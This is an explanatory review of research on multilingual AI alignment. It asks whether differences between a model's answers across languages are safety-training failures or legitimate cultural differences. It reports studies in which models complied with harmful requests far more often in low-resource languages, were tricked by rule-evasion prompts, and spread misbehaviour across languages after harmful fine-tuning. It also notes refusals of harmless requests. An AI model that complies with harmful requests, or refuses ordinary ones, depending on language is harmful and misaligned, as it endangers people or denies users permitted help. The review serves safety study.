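# Multilingual AI alignment: a failure to generalise or a difference in values?

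## What multilingual alignment is, and two readings of a difference between languages

Alignment means getting a language model, a computer program that produces text, to behave as intended. Multilingual alignment is the study of how to do this in every language the model's users write in. The best-known models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answer in dozens of languages. People disagree about whose intentions should count, whether the developer's, the user's or those of the user's community.

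AI models often answer the same request differently in different languages, and researchers explain this in two ways. Some attribute it to a failure of training, in which developers taught the model how to behave mostly in English and that behaviour did not generalise to other languages. Others think it reflects real differences between communities in what people consider right or proper, which may be a good reason for the answers to differ. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, reviewed 281 papers on the social side of alignment. Of the 21 that dealt with several languages, some interpret the differences through culture and norms, while others approach them as "a technical generalization problem". Training a model to answer alike in every language would fix a fault if the first explanation is right, but under the second it would remove something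 users may have wanted.

### How a model comes to handle many languages

Developers build a language model in two stages. In the first, pre-training, the model processes an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, and at each step predicts the next word or piece of a word. When a prediction is poor, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve later predictions in similar contexts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a recurring expert review of the field, puts the number of examples in the billions or trillions and the duration at weeks or months. Nobody has to label the languages. The same weights process Spanish and Korean pages, so what the model learns from one language can help it with another.

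The mix of languages in training data is far from even. Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, had several openly downloadable models write 100,000 passages each from an empty prompt, then ran a language-identification program on the results to estimate what the models had trained on. By this estimate, English made up 92% of the training data for Meta's Llama 3.1, 75% for Google's Gemma 3 and 73% for Alibaba's Qwen 3, compared with 43% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. For Llama 2, whose language mix Meta published, the estimated ranking of languages agreed well with the real one, but a correct ranking does not guarantee correct percentages. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, cite published figures for older models that are also high, about 93% English for GPT-3 and 90% for Llama 2.

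After pre-training, a model can continue a text but is a poor assistant. Developers then use *post-training* to teach it to follow instructions, keep to rules and refuse some requests. They show it examples of good answers. They also have people compare pairs of answers, and reward the model for producing the kind those people preferred. These preferences reflect judgements about conduct as well as quality. For example, if people prefer one answer about a family quarrel to another, the model learns something about how they think a family quarrel should be handled.

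English dominates here too. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, notes that one early human-feedback method used almost entirely English data and unrepresentative labellers. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reports that most data for safety training is in English or Chinese. Developers often translate English data into other languages, a practice that *Pragyaan* (2025), a work on training data for Indian languages, lists among the usual strategies. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) audited safety data in Hausa, Swahili and French and found that some content labelled as native-authored was machine-translated from English. Sometimes developers use English data without translating it. *EstLLM* (2026) describes an Estonian model whose developers found no Estonian preference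 data and used an English set instead.

"English" is too broad a label for the language in these datasets. Nayeem and Rafiei counted words that differ between American and British usage in 21 public post-training datasets, and American forms made up 76% of them (87% in one category of safety data). These counts are better evidence of where the text came from than of the values in it.

Much of the behaviour a model learns in English carries over to other languages, which is why English data can be useful for an Estonian model. *Cross-lingual transfer* means that behaviour or knowledge learned in one language shows up in another. *English is Not All You Need* (Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues, 2026) measured it over 220 training runs on fairly small models, testing them on school mathematics and on sending correct commands to other software. Adding a single second language to English-only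 post-training raised accuracy even in languages absent from the training mix, by a median of 1.6 points in mathematics and 3.4 points in the software task. When the added language was the one tested, the gains were 8.4 and 9.3 points. Transfer was therefore only partial, and it stayed weak for low-resource languages unlike those in the training mix. A *low-resource* language has little text available for training, and a *high-resource* language has much. Dhaliwal and colleagues count Bengali as low-resource, although well over 200 million people speak it.

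Both of those tasks have one right answer whatever the language. Knowledge of a particular place seems to transfer less well between languages. Takase and Honda found that scores on mathematics and general-knowledge questions in Japanese rose with a model's total amount of training, whereas scores on questions about Japanese culture rose with the amount of training on Japanese text. The fit was loose in both cases, but if the pattern holds, a developer who cares about the usual test scores has little incentive to add more text in Japanese or any other language besides English.

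### Three requests in two languages

Suppose a user sends the same model three requests, each once in English and once in Korean.

The user asks for help with hurting someone. The model should refuse in both languages, and people on either side of the dispute agree about this, since no custom that separates English speakers from Korean speakers makes the help acceptable. If the model refuses in English and helps in Korean, the Korean answer is wrong. (Yong and colleagues list a number of studies in which commercial models behaved less safely outside English.)

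In many English-speaking offices, people can address an older colleague by first name. Korean speakers must choose a verb ending that marks their relationship to the hearer. *Building Korean linguistic resource for NLU data generation* (2026) distinguishes six styles of ending, two of them now in decline. Javanese speakers change their vocabulary as well. The word for "me" is *kula* in the formal register, used with parents and bosses, and *aku* among friends, and *LoraxBench* (2025) notes that the wrong register can seem impolite. Someone who wants a model to behave identically in every language can accept these differences if "identical" means equally respectful, but a model that gave identical advice, such as to use first names, would embarrass its Korean users.

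Finally, the user, an adult, asks whether to obey a parent who objects to a new job. Neither grammar nor any near-universal rule settles this. On the view that training has failed to carry over, the model should weigh the parent's wishes against the user's own in the same way in both languages. On the view that communities differ, the Korean answer may give the parent more weight, if Korean speakers tend to do so. That condition matters because people within a community also disagree. Xunzi, a Confucian philosopher of the third century BCE, taught that a good son sometimes declines to follow his father's orders.

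### The two readings, stated exactly

Both readings rest on the idea of a *target behaviour*: how the model ought to respond to a given request in a given setting.

On the *transfer-failure reading*, a model should respond to a given request in the same way in every language, apart from the wording. Any other difference in its behaviour is therefore an error in at least one language. Strictly speaking, such a difference is a *transfer failure* only if it arises because training in one language did not carry over to another.

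On the *normative-variation reading*, the target behaviour can vary with the user's community, because communities differ in what they consider right or acceptable (*normative variation*). The language of a request is a clue to the user's community, so a difference in behaviour between languages may be correct.

The word "can" matters in the second definition because a person can believe that some differences are legitimate without believing that all of them are. Each reading also applies to a particular request, not to a whole model, so one person may consistently hold the transfer-failure reading for violence and the normative-variation reading for advice about parents.

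Whether answers in two languages have the same target depends on how specifically the target is described. English and Korean answers about the older colleague have the same target if it is "be respectful", but different targets if it is "use this form of address". If the description is as vague as "give good advice", any two targets count as the same, which hides the dispute without resolving it. It is better to define the target by what the answer recommends, refuses or says, and to state the reasons for it separately. Dönmez and Falenska similarly ask researchers to state the wanted behaviour separately from the values or norms that justify it.

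The language of a prompt is an imperfect clue to the user's community. Spanish is the language of Mexico, Spain and some twenty other countries, and many people write in a language that is not their own. Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2026), in *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation*, give the example of a user identified to the model as British who asks an open question about literature. The model answers Shakespeare in English but Cervantes in Spanish. They call this a failure to follow instructions, and in this example it is a failure on both readings. The user's community is already known, so the switch to Spanish adds no information about it and the target should not change. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) draws a matching distinction for *localisation*, which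 means adapting answers to the user's place, law or customs. A model may localise because the user has stated a context, or merely because of the language of the prompt. Rules of the language itself are an exception, since a British user writing to a colleague in Korean still has to use the verb endings that Korean requires.

### Splitting a difference into targets and errors

Suppose a researcher can score the model's behaviour on a scale. Let the *error* in a language be the score minus the target. For any two languages A and B it follows that:

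observed difference = (target in A − target in B) + (error in A − error in B)

The difference can be written as D = [T(A) − T(B)] + [E(A) − E(B)]. This equation is true by definition, so it holds on both readings. They differ only on the first bracket, which is zero on the transfer-failure reading and may be nonzero on the normative-variation reading.

We can score each answer to the question about the parent from 1 ("decide for yourself") to 5 ("do as your parent wishes"). The numbers below are invented.

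| Case | Score in A | Score in B | Target in A | Target in B | Target difference | Error difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same target, error in A only | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Same target, errors in both | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Different targets, no error | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Different targets, error in A | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Identical answers, different targets | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
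| Identical answers, same target | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

In four of the cases, the researcher sees the same two scores, a 4 and a 2. The two-point gap could come entirely from error, entirely from a difference in norms, or partly from each. Asking the model the question ten thousand more times would make the scores more precise, but it would not show which explanation is right, because the scores contain no information about the targets. The researcher needs separate evidence about the targets.

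Even a researcher who is sure that the targets are equal cannot tell from the gap which language is off target. It may be A, or both, or B (if the common target is 4). Treating the English answer as correct is a further assumption, and it is easy to make without noticing. In the review by Yong and colleagues, about half of the English-only safety papers never mentioned the language they studied.

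The last two rows show that a model can score the same in both languages and still be misaligned. If the target is 4 in A and 2 in B, a model that scores 2 in both serves speakers of A badly, but a test that looks only for differences will miss the problem. If the target is 4 in both languages, the same model is wrong in both by the same amount, so the test again finds no difference. Resck and colleagues make the same point with a model that ignores who the user is and gives a user from Mexico the typically American answer in every language.

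This arithmetic simplifies real cases. Many questions have a range of acceptable answers. If any score from 2 to 4 is acceptable in both communities, a two-point gap within that range is neither an error nor a sign of different norms. Errors can also have causes other than transfer failure. A bad translation of the request or prejudice in the language A text can push a score off target, even though no training has failed to carry over.

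### Cause, desirability and authority

People who argue about a gap between languages are often arguing about different questions. One is what caused the gap, such as the mix of training text, a mistranslated prompt or weak transfer from English. Another is whether the gap is desirable. The first is an empirical question, but answering it does not settle the second, which needs separate evidence. A model might defer to parents more in Korean simply because Korean web pages express more deference, without anyone at the company having planned it, and Korean users may still prefer the result. A developer might also build in a difference on purpose, after carefully studying local surveys, and find that the people it was meant for resent it as a stereotype.

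*Authority*, or who may decide, is a separate question. Two people can agree on what caused the gap, and even on which Korean answer is best, and still disagree about whether a company in California is entitled to choose it for users in Seoul. The candidates include the developer, the country's government, the individual user and the speakers of the language as a group, and they will not always want the same thing. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026), a study of the company's own model, leaves all three questions open. The company does not know what in its training data drives the differences or how much of the variation is desirable, and it expects that an answer would mean weighing the views of the people who speak each language. Dönmez and Falenska, who call for more precise concepts in the field, concede that precision does not determine which norms should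 govern a model's behaviour.

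## The case that safety training fails to transfer between languages

The transfer-failure reading is most convincing for requests that a model should refuse. People who put gaps in refusal between languages down to faulty training rely on four premises:

1. The intended behaviour is the same in every language, since no community wants a model to help with violent crime.
2. Models follow it better in some languages than in others.
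3. The gaps follow the training data in each language, and not the culture of its speakers.
4. More training in a language makes its gap smaller.

Together, the shared intended behaviour and the match between gaps and training data make failed transfer the best explanation of a gap, though they do not prove it. If the intended behaviour differed between languages, a gap might be correct. If the gaps did not follow training data, they would still be errors, but they would need an explanation other than failed transfer.

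### Is the intended behaviour shared?

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, January 2026) describes a project in which public bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom tested two models in ten languages and marked the answers against a single list of criteria. An acceptable answer must not endorse or enable murder, money laundering, plagiarism or the disclosure of private information, among other things. Officials from nine quite different places managed to work with this list, which is decent evidence of a shared target, at least for crimes that nearly every legal system punishes.

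The agreement was weaker in some areas. Canada's institute, which tested Cantonese, adapted the prompts to Hong Kong but judged the answers by the law and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and some prompts written to test misuse then no longer did so. Copyright and privacy law differ too much between countries to assume a shared target. The testers also noticed that refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi avoided a blunt "no", which would seem impolite. This is consistent with the premise if the premise concerns only what help a model withholds and not how it declines.

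### How uneven the refusals are

Since 2023, researchers have repeatedly found that models refuse fewer harmful requests in low-resource languages. The joint exercise found fairly modest gaps between languages. Its participants translated over 6,000 prompts, partly by machine, and native speakers checked the translations. They tested Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, and Google's Gemma 2, both of which anyone can download. Human annotators made the final decision on whether each answer was acceptable, meaning safe and relevant.

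Vij and colleagues do not reveal which model is which. Model A gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time on average and Model B 73.7%, and in every language both stayed within about 10 to 15% of their English results. Results were usually better in English than in other languages, even Japanese and Mandarin, which have plenty of text online. Both models did worst on prompts designed to trick them into ignoring their rules. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one model answered only about half of these prompts acceptably. On privacy, though, both models did worse in English than in other languages, scoring below their best language by about 8 points for Model A and 14 points for Model B.

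These numbers are rough. The published results come from one run per language, most languages had few annotators, and the annotators sometimes changed their minds on a second reading. Many translations were literal and left English names in the middle of sentences in other languages. Some low scores may also reflect poor command of a language more than weak safety training. For example, one answer to a Telugu question switched into English and included made-up facts about a film star.

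The testers also tried a language model as an automatic grader, and it disagreed with the human annotators on 18.9% of Japanese answers and 15.0% of Telugu ones. Most larger studies rely on automatic graders, and an error of that size could create or hide a gap of 10 to 15%. Both tested models date from 2024, so the exercise cannot show how wide the gaps are in the models people use at the end of 2026.

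Small models can have much wider gaps. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three models with 7 to 9 billion weights in 23 languages, which they grouped by share of Common Crawl, the public web archive. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages with more than 1% of the archive, 78.9% in those with between 0.1 and 1%, and 43.9% in those with less. The drop was far steeper for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 (from 85.6% to 28.8%) than for Gemma 2 (from 94.5% to 70.3%). In the languages with the least text, the models refused only 9.8% of harmless requests, so they did not seem to be refusing at random, as a confused model might.

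Few researchers study such gaps. Yong and colleagues surveyed nearly 300 publications from the main conferences on language technology between 2020 and 2024. English appeared in about ten times as many safety papers as Chinese, which came second. English-only papers outnumbered all other papers combined by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024.

### Training data or culture?

Aziz and colleagues grouped languages by how much text is available in each, which helps to separate the effect of data from that of culture. The models were fairly safe in the group with the most text, which includes Dutch, Polish, Chinese and Japanese. The group with the least text consists of Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. These languages all have little text online, but their speakers live on two continents and differ widely in religion and law, so it would be odd if they happened to share a tolerant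 attitude to crime.

A comparison of European languages also suggests that safety training fails to transfer. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) put harmful requests to the standard 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. It gave unsafe answers to 0.60% of them in English and 2.85% in Italian, but to 33.65% in Slovenian and 34.55% in Latvian. Italy and Slovenia are neighbours in the European Union, and different attitudes to crimes such as bank robbery could not plausibly explain a roughly twelvefold gap between their languages. The gap was much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter version, which gave unsafe answers to 2.29% of requests in Italian and 7.43% in Slovenian.

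Developers' own reports fit this picture. Yong and colleagues examined 24 top-ranking models with published technical reports. Twenty supported a wide range of languages, but only five reports mentioned safety training and testing in more than one language. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, reviewed 50 studies, which repeatedly named much the same causes: uneven coverage in pre-training, too few preference judgements from native speakers, and poor transfer of safety training from other languages.

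### Separating the causes with an exam model

A raw refusal rate mixes several things together. A model may be careless in general, a language may be hard for it, or one particular prompt may go wrong in one particular language. A team at Stanford University tried to pull these apart. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, borrowed item response theory, a method that examiners use to tell a hard question from a weak student. Here the models are the students, the prompts are the questions, and a safe response counts as a correct answer. For prompt i, model j and language L:

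P(safe) = σ( α(i) × [ (θ(j) + δ(j,L)) − (β(i) + γ(L) + τ(i,L)) ] )

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. Zero becomes 50%, and 2 becomes about 88%.

| Symbol | Varies with | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| θ | model | How safe the model is in general |
| δ | model and language | How much safer or less safe this model is in this language than in English |
| β | prompt | How hard the prompt is to handle safely in English |
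| γ | language | How much harder the language is for all the models |
| τ | prompt and language | Extra difficulty of this one prompt in this one language |
| α | prompt | How sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones |

English is the reference language, so δ, γ and τ are zero there. As an invented example, suppose a model has θ = 1 and a prompt has β = 0 and α = 2. In English, the chance of a safe response is σ(2), or 88%. If δ = −0.2, γ = 0.1 and τ = 0.5 in Swahili, the bracketed term falls from 1 to 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, and the chance of a safe response falls to σ(0.4), or 60%. Most of that drop comes from τ, so a developer should examine this prompt in Swahili before attributing the drop to the language as a whole.

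The data alone cannot determine how to divide the difficulty between γ and τ, because a language that is hard throughout produces the same results as one in which every prompt has its own problem. The team therefore picked the 40 prompts whose difficulty changed least between languages and held their τ close to zero. For the other prompts, they assumed that most values of τ were small unless there was strong evidence otherwise in the data.

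The equation has no term for a difference in targets between languages, which matters a great deal for this dispute. A single English-language policy defines "safe" for all ten languages, so the method splits up the error but assumes a shared target.

The test ran 315 prompts in each language on 16 models, most of them at several settings for how randomly they choose words, which made 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 graded the resulting 1.9 million responses. Two of the researchers checked 300 of its grades and agreed with 93% and 97% of its safe-or-unsafe verdicts.

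### Models that are least safe in English

Surprisingly, 22 of the 61 configurations were less safe in English than in any other language. These were all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok, all four of DeepSeek and two of Claude's five. Grok gave unsafe responses to 22.0% of prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali.

The number 22 overstates the breadth of the result, because configurations of the same model behave much alike. With one configuration per model, English came last for 6 of 16 models. DeepSeek gave unsafe answers only about 3% of the time, so its English cannot have been much worse than the rest. The Grok result is harder to dismiss. Zhang and colleagues checked whether Grok seemed safer in other languages only because it had misunderstood the question, but such misunderstandings occurred in 2.2% of cases, too few to explain the gap. They also repeated the analysis with nine other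 reference languages, and English still came last for 19 to 22 configurations. On a second set of prompts, it came last for 22 of 53, though these included more GPT configurations and fewer Grok ones than before.

This result weakens the premise that gaps follow training data, at least in its simple form. If it were true, English would be the safest language for every model, because it has by far the most text and very probably the most safety training. The other premises still hold, since the models are still uneven across languages and helping a thief is still wrong in English. Culture doesn't explain the result any better, because there is no reason to think English speakers want more help with theft than Bengali speakers do.

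Perhaps a developer trained a model heavily to be helpful, mostly in English, and this helpfulness carried over to Bengali less well than the refusals did. That would also be a transfer failure, but of helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may have balanced helpfulness and safety differently, but they do not explain the mechanism. In any case, the premise needs rewording, because gaps seem to depend on what each developer taught a model in each language, and the amount of text is only a rough guide to that.

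### Bad translations and foreign concepts

Poor translation explains little of the gaps, accounting for only about 1% of the variation in τ. It did produce a few extreme cases, including one in which "hot-wire a car" became "warm a car", a harmless request. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated 945 translated prompts and found 40 of them poor or unintelligible.

The same speakers then examined 30 prompts with perfect translations and extreme values of τ, and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. Some used American racial slurs, or mentioned the FBI or US social security numbers. Five of the 12 seemed less threatening, less specific or different in tone to a local reader. The researchers chose these 30 prompts for their extreme values, so the result can't be used to estimate how common such mismatches are among prompts in general.

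Most of the 12 also probably do not show a difference in values. A Thai speaker who has never heard of a social security number may still object strongly to identity theft. The prompts that lost their threatening tone come closer to showing one, because what counts as a threat depends partly on custom.

Differences in norms poorly explain which kinds of harm had large values of τ. Theft, property crime and weapons were among them, while prompts about discrimination had smaller values. If differences in norms caused the gaps, one would expect the reverse, since communities disagree more about what counts as discrimination than about whether stealing is wrong. Zhang and colleagues point to earlier work that found models match physical concepts between languages less well than abstract ones.

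When asked the same thing ten times in a low-resource language, a model was also more likely to refuse on some tries and comply on others. This inconsistency looks more like a rule the model has only partly learned than a different rule.

The tests also counted some undesirable refusals as safe. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 prompts harmless or mostly harmless, including one from a user who wanted to stop criminals from using their credit card.

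### Literal and localised requests

A more direct way to separate language from culture is to keep the language fixed and change the cultural content. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) did this in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*. They machine-translated a set of harmful English questions, and native speakers corrected these literal versions. The native speakers then wrote a localised version of each question, with the same harmful purpose but with idioms and settings from their own communities.

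The team compared these versions inside the models. While a model processes a request, it represents the request as a long list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in space. If we average the points for harmful requests and subtract the average for harmless ones, we get an arrow that runs from "harmless" to "harmful":

- English arrow = average of harmful English requests − average of harmless English requests
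- literal arrow = average of literal harmful requests − average of harmless requests in the same language
- localised arrow = average of localised harmful requests − average of harmless requests in the same language

Cosine similarity is 1 if two arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Across three models and four languages, the similarity between the literal and localised arrows was between 0.95 and 0.996. The similarity of either one to the English arrow was between −0.15 and 0.15 in 11 of the 12 model-language pairs. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at about 0.46.

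On the face of it, a change of cultural content made almost no difference, while a change of language made an enormous one. The models' behaviour agrees with this. They had on average a 1.05% chance of beginning a standard refusal to a literal request and a 1.15% chance for a localised one. (These figures cover only a list of stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and its local equivalents, so they miss any refusal worded differently.)

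However, the similarity between the literal and localised arrows is weaker evidence than it looks. Both arrows start from the same point, the average of the harmless requests in that language. If both sets of harmful questions differ from the harmless ones in length, style or topic, both arrows will reflect that difference, regardless of how the model processes the cultural content. The localised questions are also rewrites of the literal ones and keep much of their wording.

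A more basic limit is that the experiment cannot show what happens when two communities want different answers. The rewriting changed the setting of each request but not its purpose, so the right response to both versions is a refusal. This can show only whether local details confuse a model. The experiment also used only models with 7 to 8 billion weights, whose developers had not given them safety training in African languages, and those models often repeated themselves or switched language. For such models, language very probably accounts for most of the gap in refusals.

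Local content can still affect whether a safety failure is noticed. Lemofouet and colleagues describe an open OpenAI model that, when answering in Hausa, presented toxic local products as safe for people. A test translated from English is unlikely to include those products. Hausa and English speakers both want to avoid being poisoned, so this failure doesn't reflect a difference in values either, but a developer needs local knowledge to notice it.

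### Recognising harm without refusing it

When a model answers a harmful request in Amharic, it may have failed to detect the harm, or detected it and answered anyway. Aziz and colleagues tried to find out which. They used ten high-resource languages to identify a direction in the models' internal activations that represents harmfulness, then scored requests in other languages along it. In most languages, a harmful request scored higher than a harmless one more than 85% of the time, sometimes even where the model seldom refused. But harmful requests scored lower in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, so fewer reached the level at which the models usually refuse. When the researchers strengthened the harmfulness signal, the models refused again in many cases, though they still answered some harmful requests.

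On this account, the models carried over some recognition of harm but not the habit of acting on it, as we would expect if safety training had only partly transferred. A model that had learned a more permissive norm from Amharic web pages would presumably not have marked the request as harmful. Oppong and colleagues give their own example, in which a Mistral model complied with a harmful request in fluent, correct Swahili.

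The two studies' results are not easy to reconcile. Both cover Swahili and Amharic in small models, yet Oppong and colleagues found almost no agreement with the English arrow, and in a few cases an arrow that pointed slightly the other way. This may be partly because one team pooled ten languages while the other used English alone. The teams also used different prompts and measured at different depths in the models. In addition, a trained measurement can pick up information that the model does not use. For now, it is safer to say that signs of harm are often present in the models than that the models recognise harm.

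*Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) links transfer to how far languages share the internal pathways a model uses to refuse requests. Responses were safer in languages that shared more of these pathways with high-resource languages, and safety in those languages fell more when the researchers switched the shared pathways off.

Bad behaviour can spread between languages in the same way. *Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment* reports that small models from the multilingual Tiny Aya family, trained on harmful English text, misbehaved in English and in all seven other languages tested, from Portuguese to Yoruba. The misbehaviour was strongest in languages whose representations inside the model overlapped most with a direction associated with it. Languages that benefit more from English safety training may therefore also be more vulnerable to harmful English training.

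### Does more training close the gap?

Training can also remove differences between languages that users want. A gap that shrinks with training is therefore evidence of an error only where the desired behaviour is the same across languages, as it is for most of the harmful requests discussed here.

The most detailed comparison comes from Krasnodębska and colleagues. They took two sizes of Llama 3.1 that others had modified to stop refusing, and trained them to refuse again using pairs of answers, one a refusal and one harmful. They varied the languages of the pairs, then tested the models in twelve European languages. The table gives the average percentage of unsafe answers.

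| Training data | Pairs | 8-billion model | 70-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (refusals removed) | 0 | 59.38 | 67.93 |
| English only | 2,889 | 2.52 | 5.12 |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 3.20 | 2.89 |
| All except English | 31,779 | 2.13 | 2.01 |
| All twelve equally | 34,668 | 3.52 | 0.47 |

Most of the refusal training carried over from English in both models, which is more transfer than earlier work would suggest. Yong and colleagues concluded from that earlier work that training against toxic language transfers well between languages but refusal training does not.

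The larger model otherwise behaved as the fourth premise predicts. After English-only training, it gave unsafe answers to 0.05% of requests in English and 19.80% in Slovenian. Training in all twelve languages reduced the Slovenian figure to 1.47%. The smaller model's results went against the prediction. Krasnodębska and colleagues write that the balanced data worked best for both sizes, but by their own averages the smaller model was safer after English-only training than after training on the balanced data, and safest when they left English out.

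The balanced set was also twelve times as large as the English one, so the larger model may have gained as much from the number of examples as from the mix of languages. Another set of runs avoids this problem, but only for the smaller model. The team trained it on one language at a time, with the same number of pairs for each. In seven of the eleven languages other than English, English pairs led to fewer unsafe answers than pairs in the language itself. For example, 8.07% of answers in Latvian were unsafe after training on Latvian pairs, compared with 6.16% after training on English pairs. Transfer in the other direction was poor. After training on Latvian alone, the model gave unsafe answers to 35% of English requests.

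These results may overstate how well English-only training works, for two reasons. First, Meta had already trained these models to refuse, and a few thousand English examples may have restored refusal behaviour that the removal did not fully erase. Second, the table counts a refusal as safe even if the user cannot read it, and English-only training made the smaller model much more likely to answer in the wrong language. The share of replies in the user's own language fell by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian.

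Results for Italian are also mixed. In *AI Safety Lost in Translation*, Wu and Brandao (2026) trained small Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on examples of safe answers, either in English alone or in both English and Italian. Before this training, most of the models were less safe in Italian than in English. English-only training sometimes did not improve safety in Italian and made some models worse, but bilingual training repeatedly did worse than other remedies. Careful instructions in the prompt generally worked.

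The content of the additional training also matters. According to Lemofouet and colleagues, one team found that teaching a model a new language can weaken its refusals even if all the new text is harmless. In a Hindi project, 40,000 carefully filtered preference examples worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. The developers of LionGuard 2, a filter for harmful content in Singapore, found that crudely translated training data made the filter worse.

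## What training a model to behave alike in every language changes

When a team trains a model to refuse requests in Latvian for help with a bank robbery, it can safely assume that the right answer is the same as in English. But some training methods push a model towards matching answers in every language, whatever the question. In tests, this has made models better at general knowledge and worse at questions about local life.

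### When consistency is the right aim

A model is *consistent* across languages if its answers to the same request from the same user mean the same thing in each language. Consistency differs from accuracy. Resck and colleagues point out that a model can score 60% in two languages while getting different questions right in each.

Consistency training pushes the difference between a model's behaviour in two languages towards zero, whether that difference comes from the targets or from errors. If the targets are equal, the training makes the errors equal too, though not necessarily zero. If the targets differ, it forces an error in at least one language.

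Consistency is therefore the right aim if the same answer is right in every language and training moves the model towards a good answer. The model should treat violent crime the same way in every language. It should also answer a question about literature the same way in every language once it knows that the user is British, which is the kind of case Resck and colleagues set out to fix. Whether the languages converge on a good answer depends on the standard the training method uses, which is usually English.

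### Four ways to make languages agree

*Rethinking Cross-Lingual Alignment* (Han, Agrawal and Briakou, 2025) applied four methods to the same model, the 12-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 3, before any post-training. The model processes text in 48 successive steps, called layers. Each layer produces a new list of numbers representing the text, called activations.

The simplest method is to train on translated instructions. Han and colleagues took 6,000 English requests with their answers from a public dataset, translated them into six languages with Google Translate, and trained the model to produce the answer in each language. The model becomes more uniform because it is trained on the same content in every language, although the procedure doesn't compare languages directly.

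Another method pulls the internal representations of translations together. It alternates ordinary training with a second loss, a number that training tries to make small:

L = −log [ exp(cos(h_s, h_t)) / Σ_b exp(cos(h_s, h_b)) ]

Here h_s stands for the model's average activations for a sentence at a middle layer (layer 24), and h_t for those of its translation. The sum runs over every sentence b in the current batch, with activations h_b. The function cos is cosine similarity, and exp turns each similarity into a positive number. The fraction is large, and the loss small, when a sentence's activations are closer to those of its translation than to those of the other sentences. For example, if a sentence has a similarity of 0.9 to its translation and 0.1 to two unrelated sentences, the loss is about 0.64. If all three similarities are 0.5, the loss is about 1.10. The formula has no term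 for what the model should answer, so training brings the activations for two translations of a question closer together even if speakers of the two languages need different answers.

Preference training across languages uses pairs of answers that are translations of each other. For a Korean question, training makes the Korean answer more probable and the English answer less probable, and for an English question it does the reverse. This is meant to let the model use what it learned in English when it writes in Korean. The pairs teach the model only which language to use, because both answers have the same content, which came from an English dataset.

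Steering a model towards English needs no training. Han and colleagues ran 100 questions through the model in English and in another language, subtracted the other language's activations from the English ones, and averaged the differences. The average is a vector, a list of numbers that points from the other language towards English. They then added twice this vector to the activations at layer 20 each time the model answered a question.

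### Taking the strongest language as the standard

For safety training, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, made the use of one language as the standard explicit. MPO stands for multilingual reward gap optimisation. It starts from a safe and an unsafe answer to the same request and measures how strongly the model favours the safe one:

RG = (1/|y_w|) log π(y_w | x) − (1/|y_l|) log π(y_l | x)

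In this formula, RG is the reward gap, x is the request, y_w is the safe answer and y_l is the unsafe one. The term π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to request x, and |y| is the answer's length in tokens, the pieces of words that a model handles. Dividing by length matters because unsafe answers tend to be longer than refusals.

In Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, the gap was 1.58 in English, so a typical token of the safe answer was nearly five times as probable as one of the unsafe answer. In Swahili, the gap was 0.05, so a typical token of the safe answer was only about 5% more probable. Harmful requests succeeded 9% of the time in English and 57% in Swahili.

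MPO then trains the model to reduce this loss, averaged over the examples:

L₁ = (β × RG_t − RG_d)²

RG_t is the gap in the language to be improved, RG_d is the gap in the model's dominant language, and β is a constant that scales both. Zhao and colleagues compute RG_d from a frozen copy of the original model, so it remains a fixed standard during training. A second term penalises changes to the model's activations for requests in the dominant language.

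The method worked well with very little data. Zhao and colleagues translated 100 pairs of answers into six languages and trained Llama on them. The average success rate of attacks on one set of harmful prompts fell from 31.9% to 6.0%, compared with 11.5% for the best rival method trained on the same pairs. The rate fell even in English, the language that served as the standard, from 14.6% to 2.2%.

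Even when the target is the same in every language, MPO depends on the model's behaviour in the dominant language being close to that target. When Zhao and colleagues used Bengali as the standard instead of English, attacks succeeded 58.2% of the time, far more often than before training. Chinese worked better than English for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and English would be a poor standard for Grok, which the Stanford team found to be less safe in English than in any other language they tested.

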